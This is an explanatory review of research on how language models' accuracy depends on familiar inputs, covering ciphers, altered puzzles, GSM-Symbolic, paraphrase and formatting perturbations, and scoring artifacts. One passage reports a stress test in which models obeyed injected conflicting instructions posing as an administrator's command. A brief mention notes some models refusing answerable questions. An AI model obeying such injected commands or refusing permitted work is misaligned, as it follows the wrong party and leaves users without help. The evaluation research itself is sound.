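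On new mazes like those it had trained on, the length of the model's reasoning roughly matched the number of steps needed. The match disappeared on some mazes of a different design. The researchers then tested 100 grids with no walls, which should be the easiest problems possible. The model solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its length limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how far a problem is from the training data more than how hard it is.

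Their model had about 380 million parameters and learned by imitating an algorithm, so the result may not carry over to o1. If it does, o1's extra tokens are still a sign of frequency sensitivity, because they show which variants are unfamiliar, but they would not show that o1 was using the extra text to solve a harder problem. For the second-letter acronyms, at least, the longer reasoning almost always ended in the right answer.

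Harder problems change more than the length of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracks the internal activity of models as they write out their reasoning. Even after a correction for length, this activity followed a different path on harder problems. In programming, the difference was clearest in models trained to reason.

### Memorization inside the reasoning

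Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often a given phrase appeared in o1's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, could do this for OLMo 2, an open model with searchable training text. They tested the 13-billion-parameter version on school maths problems and then on rarer variants with larger numbers, decimals or numbers in base 2. Its accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 25.6%. Some of that drop must come from difficulty, since long numbers and decimals are harder to calculate with whether or not they are rare.

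When OLMo 2 only had to evaluate formulas, writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8% on common inputs and from 11.3% to 39.3% on rare ones. The gap between common and rare inputs grew from 22 points to about 50, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that longer reasoning relies more on memorized patterns. But writing out the steps also more than tripled the model's accuracy on rare inputs, raising it from 34% to 44% of its accuracy on common ones.

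The team also looked for memorization in individual tokens. For each token, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and checked whether its ranking matched how often each candidate appears with the surrounding words in the training text. A close match suggests that the model was following a familiar phrase. In one case, the model was counting how many times a fruit appeared in a list and wrote the wrong number, 5. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in its training text.

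On common inputs, these memorization scores were higher in correct steps than in incorrect ones, while on rare inputs the pattern reversed. This fits the Bayesian account well, since a pull towards familiar text should help when the right answer is familiar and hurt otherwise.

Li and colleagues report that the words immediately before a token were the main source of memorization for up to 67% of wrong tokens. Their method assigns every wrong token to one of three sources (the words just before it, the question, or the earlier reasoning), with no category for errors unrelated to memorization. The 67% is a share among those sources, not the share of errors that memorization caused. How well the scores pick out mistakes is a better guide. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random.

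### Rare programming languages in 2026

There seems to be no published rerun of the cipher and acronym tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test is *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), from earlier in the year, which gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in Python and JavaScript and then in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even though the prompt included full documentation and the model could correct its program up to five times.

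Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. The scores also don't closely match how common each language is. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code repositories labelled Brainfuck, 125 labelled Whitespace and 86 labelled Befunge-98, a language whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. But the models did best in Befunge-98, the rarest of the three, and solved nothing in Whitespace.

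In a June 2026 follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents much more freedom, letting them edit files and run programs while they worked on problems in four of the languages. According to the blogger Vaughan in *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

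The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the obscure language instead of writing it directly, then tested and corrected those programs. In another post, Vaughan (2026) reports that scores fell by as much as 63 points when the researchers banned this approach. So GPT-5.4 could learn enough about a rare language to build a translator for it, but struggled to write code in the language directly.

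### A bias or a missing method

A bias towards common answers does not show that a model lacks a general method. In the "owl" example, the model has a working but imperfect decoder, and the bias influences the answer alongside it. People have some of the same bias. McCoy and colleagues note that humans process probable sentences more easily, though they expect the effect to be weaker in people than in models and did not test human subjects.

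The effect of rare tasks is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 2% with a shift of 2 on the same ordinary sentences, so the prior was the same in both cases and the decoding must have been different. The size of its errors supports this. Its answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence with a shift of 13, but 68.4 changes away with a shift of 10, so its answers for a shift of 10 had little to do with the message. When it had to answer immediately, GPT-4 seems to have had a usable procedure for three popular shifts and almost nothing for the rest.

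But this was a limit on what GPT-4 could do without writing anything down. When it spelled out the letters, its accuracy depended on how many steps each shift required, as we would expect from a general but unreliable method. It scored nearly perfectly on the number version, so it could apply such a method well when the task took another form. And o1, which works through steps by default, scored about the same on common and rare variants until the team made them harder.

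The second step of the argument from brittleness holds that success on familiar tasks rests on heuristics tied to common inputs. GPT-4's immediate answers to ciphers fit that description, but o1's results mostly do not, even though the probability of the answer still made a difference of 45 points. A model can therefore be highly sensitive to frequency and still have a method that works on rare tasks.

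## Well-known problems with altered details

Some problems appear so often online that a model may have learned their solutions as well as a general method for solving similar problems. Researchers test for this by altering the details of a well-known problem. They can give a school mathematics problem new names and numbers, or add a sentence that is irrelevant to the answer. They can also change a famous puzzle so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Unlike the base-9 sums, these tests don't require the model to work under an unusual rule.

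### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems that developers often use to measure models' mathematical ability. Models may have seen some of its test questions in training, which would inflate their scores. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals, then tested 25 models on them.

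GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its math problems. In one problem, the model has to calculate the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10. A separate set of problems includes an added sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

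| Accuracy in 2024 (%) | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that these models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. They drew no conclusion about the models' goals.

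### How large the drops really were

Most models did slightly worse with new names and numbers, but 100 original questions are too few to measure a small drop. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Its score of 82.1% on the new questions falls within that range. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested the 25 models individually and found that only three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. When they compared the models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

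They also noticed that some of the new questions had larger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop, but one template isn't enough to tell how much larger numbers mattered across all 100.

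Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small and openly available. Eight had a significant drop, but four of those drops were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, the only explanation the researchers could find was that the models were repeating learned patterns.

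Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will get it right whatever names appear in it. Gemma2-9B sometimes solved an original question but failed a copy in which only the names had changed, even though the new names couldn't have made the arithmetic harder. This shows that the model was unreliable, but a model that makes occasional random slips would also fail some copies, whether or not it had memorized the original. A drop in average accuracy would be better evidence of memorization, and GPT-4o's average barely fell.

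### The irrelevant sentence

The drops caused by an irrelevant sentence are much larger, and Ivanova and colleagues found that they were significant for every model. The idea goes back to *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which added irrelevant information to school maths problems. In the best-known example from *GSM-Symbolic*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

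The models that answered 185 subtracted the five small kiwis, but we can't tell why from the answer alone. They may have learned that a phrase like "but five of them" in a word problem usually calls for subtraction. Or they may have assumed that nobody would mention the small kiwis unless they affected the answer.

Some of the added sentences make the second explanation quite reasonable. One question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. o1-preview's mistake on another question is harder to excuse. That question asked what a shopper should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% cheaper last year, but the model took 10% off the current prices.

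*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to separate the two explanations. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the questions with irrelevant sentences, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. In March 2026 they tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the added sentences and judged only 117 truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. It rejected one saying that a basketball player's three-point baskets were later counted as two-pointers, which could change the total. On the 117 questions that remained, accuracy fell by no more than two points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

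The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o was in the 2024 study, and its drop vanished too, so the choice of sentences must explain more of the change than any progress since then. The filter may also have removed too much. If GPT-5.5 misjudges relevance in the same way as the models under test, it will have thrown out exactly the sentences that mislead them, so human judges would have been a better check.

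### Puzzles whose familiar answer is wrong

An error is easier to trace when the altered problem has a different answer that the original method cannot produce. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and gave each a near-identical twin that needs a completely different solution. Here is one pair:

1. In the original, two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after 300 / 130, or about 2.3 hours.
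2. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other. The gap now grows by 130 km every hour. After *t* hours it is 300 + 130*t* km, which is never zero, so the cars never meet.
3. A model that recites the familiar solution adds the speeds, divides 300 by the total and again answers 2.3 hours.

Someone who made an arithmetic slip while solving the altered problem would have no reason to arrive at 2.3 hours. That number is the solution to the original problem, so it almost certainly came from there. Wrong answers to base-9 sums can sometimes be traced this way too, but altered puzzles are designed to make it possible.

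OpenAI's o1 failed this problem. Its score fell from 86% on the original problems to 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86% to 23%. The average drop across all models was 52 points. Reasoning models did better than others on the original problems but had little or no advantage on the altered versions.

### Tracing errors to the original puzzle

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 famous puzzles to make the answer obvious, then counted how often errors came from the original puzzle. GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals but only 20% of the trivial versions. The scores were 87% and 60% for o1, and 88% and 74% for its successor, o3.

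Human annotators then checked the models' solutions for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Of o1's 39 wrong solutions to the trivial puzzles, 32 contained such material, and 22 were almost exact copies of the original solution. Of GPT-4o's 78 wrong solutions, 63 contained such material. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Remembered solutions that no longer fitted were among the main sources of error.

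A model can also be reciting when its answer is correct. In one famous puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. The numbers of chameleons of each colour leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by three. Every meeting takes one away from two of the colours and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as taking one away, so all three remainders shift together and always stay different. But if every chameleon were the same colour, the other two colours would both have zero chameleons and therefore the same remainder.

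In the trivial version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. o1 correctly answered that this is possible, but it adapted the remainder argument, which shows only that an all-maroon ending isn't ruled out, not that the chameleons can reach it. A test that checked only final answers would have missed this flaw. The annotators found five more correct answers from o1 that contained material from the original problem.

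Malek and colleagues also checked whether the models could solve the trivial problems at all. They moved 64 of the problems to a new setting with the same logic. In one problem, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. All nine models tested did better in the new setting. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the familiar wording caused only some of the failures, since o1 still got about four in ten of these easy problems wrong in the new setting.

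These results support the second step of the argument from brittleness, that success on familiar tasks rests on something tied to common inputs. They support it more directly than a low score could, because the borrowed solution is visible in the model's answer. But the models solved some of the same problems once the wording no longer resembled a famous puzzle, so a model that recites an answer may still have another way to find one. Neither Malek and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues extend their conclusions from reasoning to goals.

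### Recitation or a corrected misprint

A person asked when two cars driving apart will meet may suspect a misprint and answer the question the writer seems to have intended. That answer is also 2.3 hours. We can tell from the error that it came from the original problem, but not whether the model overlooked the change or noticed and corrected it.

Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal meaning. o1's score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41%, but the average gap between scores on the original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and some models refused to say whether a game was fair because the question didn't define fairness.

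A model might still distrust the question after this assurance. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) presents 164 altered maths problems and puzzles designed to expose what it calls reasoning rigidity, in which a model understands a condition but ignores or mistrusts it and reasons in its preferred way instead. The model's mistake is then in how it uses the information, not in how it reads the question. Suspicion of a misprint is a less convincing explanation for the chameleon puzzle, though, because an island with 15 purple chameleons is no stranger than one with 13.

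### Altered riddles in 2026

Newer models still make this kind of mistake, at least when they answer without reasoning first. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 popular riddles and altered versions with no trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days later.

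The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they looked for a trick that wasn't there. The 100 adults who saw the same riddles got 80.5% of the altered ones right and 50.5% of the real ones, even though the question "How is that possible?" suggests that something needs explaining and might reasonably lead a reader to expect a trick. The models often had a remembered solution to mislead them, but these adults did not, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle.

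To measure that memory directly, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence than the overall drop because it connects failures on particular altered riddles to memory of their originals.

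All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, by widely varying amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually identified when there was no trick, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, which gave the models little opportunity to detect that a familiar riddle had changed.

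## The same question in different words and formats

A small change to a riddle can alter its correct answer. Researchers also make changes that should not affect the answer, such as rewording a question, misspelling some words or adding blank lines. They call any deliberate change to a prompt a perturbation. A model that works from the meaning of a question should give the same answer after a perturbation that preserves that meaning. When it doesn't, the model may not be the only cause, because a change in wording can also cause errors in the program that collects and marks the answers.

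### Consistency and accuracy

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT and similar early language models, which filled in missing words. Such a model might complete "Seinfeld premiered on" with NBC and "Seinfeld originally aired on" with ABC. The two sentences mean the same thing, so at least one answer must be wrong.

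The team collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of wordings of the same fact on which the model gives the same answer, correct or not. A fact with *n* wordings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs. The table illustrates this with invented answers from two models. The correct answers are Showtime for *Homeland* and NBC for *Seinfeld*.

| Wording | Model A, *Homeland* | Model A, *Seinfeld* | Model B, *Homeland* | Model B, *Seinfeld* |
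|---|---|---|---|---|
| "premiered on" | Showtime | ABC | Showtime | ABC |
| "originally aired on" | Showtime | ABC | HBO | NBC |
| "was first shown on" | Showtime | ABC | Showtime | ABC |
| "made its debut on" | Showtime | ABC | HBO | NBC |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Pairs that agree | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Both models have an accuracy of 50%, but model A's consistency is 100% and model B's is 33%.

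The large version of BERT had an accuracy of 48.1% and a consistency of 61.1%, even though the task was made easier by limiting it to plausible answers. It got 29.5% of the facts right in every wording. Its consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right, so some of the inconsistency came from guessing.

A model can answer consistently without knowing the particular fact. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues used a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, which was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. They also note that ordinary training does not explicitly target consistency. When they added training that rewarded agreement between paraphrases, BERT became more consistent, including on kinds of fact that this training had not covered.

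### Spacing and punctuation

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the format of prompts but kept the wording the same. One prompt might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, while another might use capital letters or different punctuation. They tested these formats on 53 tasks, mainly with openly available models such as Meta's Llama 2, and included worked examples in the prompts.

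The spread is a model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread measured was 76 points, for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread.

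The 76-point figure is an extreme case, and the median is a better guide to a typical task. But the spread can only grow as researchers try more formats, so testing ten probably understates the full range. No single format suited every model, either. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another about 14% of the time.

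Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, instead of scoring what the model wrote. Later work found that this kind of scoring can itself produce large swings in results.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Many researchers expected larger and newer models to grow out of this sensitivity. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested that expectation with two commercial models and six openly available ones. They applied four groups of perturbation to existing tests:

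- Word-level changes misspell words, split or merge them, delete small words such as "of", or insert runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each drop comes from the most harmful change in its group.

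| Model | Accuracy on unchanged prompts (%) | Drop from word-level changes (points) | Drop from padding | Drop from augmentation | Drop from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

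Paraphrasing, which changes the most words, did almost no harm to any of these models except GPT-5, which ran with very little reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest it may have tidied the questions and made them easier. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most points from runs of extra spaces, and it lost 4.3 points from misspellings. The misspelling program gave each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than most people's. Claude gained 1.5 points when the prompt had spaces around it, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

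The perturbations rarely damaged the questions. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest ones and found only five in which the question had lost something essential. Human experts labelled a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the judge.

The largest drops came in programming. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score on a coding test from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code. It might write "numbe r" instead of "number", and the program would not run. That would be a serious fault in a coding tool, but Romanou and colleagues attribute it to the copying rather than the models' reasoning.

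### Brittleness and difficulty

A model's results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can be right in one version and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question and *P* is the perturbation:

Var(*Y*) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>P</sub>[*Y* | *D*]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>P</sub>(*Y* | *D*)]

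The first term on the right measures how much the model's average score differs between questions. The second measures how much its score varies between versions of the same question. A model's brittleness score is the second term as a share of the total. Here is the calculation for the two invented models above:

1. Each model gets half of its answers right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
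2. Model A averages 1 on *Homeland* and 0 on *Seinfeld*. All of the variance lies between the questions, and its brittleness score is 0%.
3. Model B averages 0.5 on both. All of the variance lies between wordings, and its brittleness score is 100%.

Perturbations accounted for about half of the variance in most of the openly available models, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. This share can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 99 right in every version and the last one right in half of its versions. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its brittleness score is about 50%, because there is so little other variation. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so their scores include any random variation between runs. They therefore describe the scores as upper bounds.

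A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six openly available models in 63% of cases. This is a reason for caution when choosing a model by its rank, but a swap between two models with similar scores is enough to change the ranking.

Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to small changes in a question's text. Misspellings, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered without written reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. These changes also made the reasoning worse, according to an AI judge.

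### How much change a model can take

Most of these studies apply each perturbation at one strength. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven kinds of perturbation at five levels of strength. Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 school maths problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used for their templates. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems.

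| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |
| Formatting | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |
| Misspellings and other noise | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse | Level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | No collapse | No collapse | Level 1 | No collapse |
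| Extra background material | No collapse | No collapse | Level 3 | No collapse |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable question | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The first five kinds of change leave the question and the instructions intact. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, withstood all five at every level. The weaker models failed on different changes, so a single robustness score would hide which changes cause each model to fail.

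The performance of all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a command at level 5 that is presented as coming from an administrator. A model that obeys the command has followed the wrong instruction, but it may still be able to solve the problem. A person who believed the command was genuine might also obey it.

The unanswerable questions change the problem itself, and their five levels are types of question, not degrees of difficulty. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models noticed in only 7% to 8% of cases. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary maths, noticed in 47%. Here the models were too consistent, because they applied the usual procedure to questions that needed a different response.

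Golsefid tested only one type of task and used AI models to create and check the altered problems. The paraphrase and format results still match the finding in *Brittlebench* that simple rewording has little effect on the average scores of most recent models.

### Scoring that exaggerates the problem

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six tests, each in 12 templates that varied the wording of the instructions and the labels on the options, and scored the results in two ways.

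The first was the usual automatic method, which scores multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Sclar and colleagues had done. For some other tests, it compares the model's words with a reference answer, so a model can lose marks for a synonym or an unexpected answer format. In the second method, the model wrote its answer and another AI model judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

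On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the automatic method, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average, was 28 points under the automatic method and half a point with the AI judge. The ranking of the four openly available models was also much more stable across templates with the AI judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

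An AI judge might hide real differences by being too generous, so the team had people mark a sample of the answers, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. The judge wasn't necessary for competition maths, where the automatic method could recognise equivalent expressions and gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

These results suggest that some of the spread in Sclar and colleagues' study may have been an artifact of measurement. They do not show that all of it was, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models, all trained to follow instructions, and did not repeat the earlier experiment.

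Limiting how much a model may write can have a similar effect. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or one of three grades of insult. Seven models had to answer in one token. Accuracy was significantly lower than on the unchanged questions in 24 of the 35 combinations of model and word type.

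The researchers then repeated the test and let the models write freely. Only four of the 35 comparisons still showed a significant drop. With a random word added, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59.1% to 45.9% when limited to one token, but only from 79.4% to 77.7% when it could write freely.

One likely reason is that when a model can write only one token, that token has to be the answer. A model that started by commenting on the banana would score nothing, even if it would have gone on to solve the problem. The limit also prevents a model from writing out any steps. Even without the limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 38.2% to 34.3% when the team added a random word.

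Shimgekar and colleagues read their results as consistent with earlier evidence that models rely on shallow heuristics. In three small models, they also found that adding a word strengthened internal features that respond to such changes and tended to weaken features that had stayed stable. They suggest the added word diverts computation from the task. But they chose the responsive features because their activity varied most between versions of a question, so the selection method produces some of this contrast. The main results also come from the one-token condition, and the free answers give much weaker support for a general reliance on shallow heuristics.

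Scoring may explain some of the results in *Brittlebench* too. The models could reason freely, but the program counted only an answer placed between two specified tags. Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompts included worked examples and padding with quotation marks, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model probably often failed to put an answer between the tags. Those formatting errors would be weak evidence of whether it understood the questions.

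The same may apply, to a lesser degree, to Claude Opus 4.5. In the main results, misspellings, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. In the separate analysis of written reasoning, the drop was 2.8 points when the model answered without such reasoning, but that analysis excluded questions where the program could not extract an answer. The two figures may also weight the six tests differently, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of extraction alone.

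### Fragility that better scoring does not remove

A model's overall score can stay the same while its individual answers change, for example if a new wording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, 73% of questions were either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

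Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. That holds for average scores but is too strong for individual hard questions, since the answers to almost half the GPQA Diamond questions changed between right and wrong at least once. Still, agreement across 12 templates is a demanding standard, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly in each template would get all 12 right only 54% of the time.

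Deliberately difficult paraphrases expose more of this instability. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that other models would get them wrong. An AI judge rejected any rewording that changed the meaning, and the team tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in their original form. The models wrote free answers, so the errors can't be explained by a one-token limit or a fixed format.

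On one set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 26.0% of questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. Reasoning training does not seem to be enough to prevent these errors. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, failed on 38.1% of single paraphrases, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 39.8%. Longer reasoning may do little to help with a question that depends on recalling a fact.

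These rates overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the paraphraser was trained to cause errors. The test also leaves out questions that a model first got wrong but would have got right in another wording, and some of the original correct answers will have been lucky guesses. This helps explain why paraphrases cause so many failures here but hardly change the average scores in *Brittlebench*. Still, paraphrases from a model without this training also caused many errors. On a test of common misconceptions, they made Llama 3.1-8B fail on 34.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 55.1% for the trained paraphraser.

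Yu and colleagues then used their paraphrases to train Qwen3-8B. The share of simple factual questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. So the model became more consistent without learning more facts, much as BERT had in the experiment by Elazar and colleagues. Training can reduce at least some of this inconsistency.

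The most dramatic results are therefore the least informative about the models. Swings of tens of points between formats mostly come from older or smaller models, from scoring that doesn't use the model's written answer, or from programs that accept only one form of reply. The models themselves lose a few points when a prompt is full of typing errors or stray spaces, and they tend to change their answers on hard questions and on facts they have only partly learned. That tendency was much weaker in GPT-5 than in small models.

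These results support the argument from brittleness less than the headline figures suggest. A model that recalls a fact in one wording but not in another retrieves it unreliably, which fits the idea that it uses heuristics tied to familiar phrasing. But the stronger models in Golsefid's test solved the same maths problems despite heavy rewording and noise, as they would if they used a general method. None of these teams draws a conclusion about goals or tests whether a model's stated values change with the wording.

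## Easy questions asked repeatedly, and whether the failures shrink

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each token by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates. It may answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Testing each question once shows how often a model is right on average, but not whether it would answer the same question correctly every time.

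*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, they averaged 85.8%.

### How the exam measures consistency

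Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on one try. A second test asks each question five times and gives credit only for five right answers. The model's new score depends on where its mistakes fall:

- If each try has an independent 0.97 chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.86. The score drops to 86%.
- If the model always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right, asking again changes nothing. The score stays at 97%.

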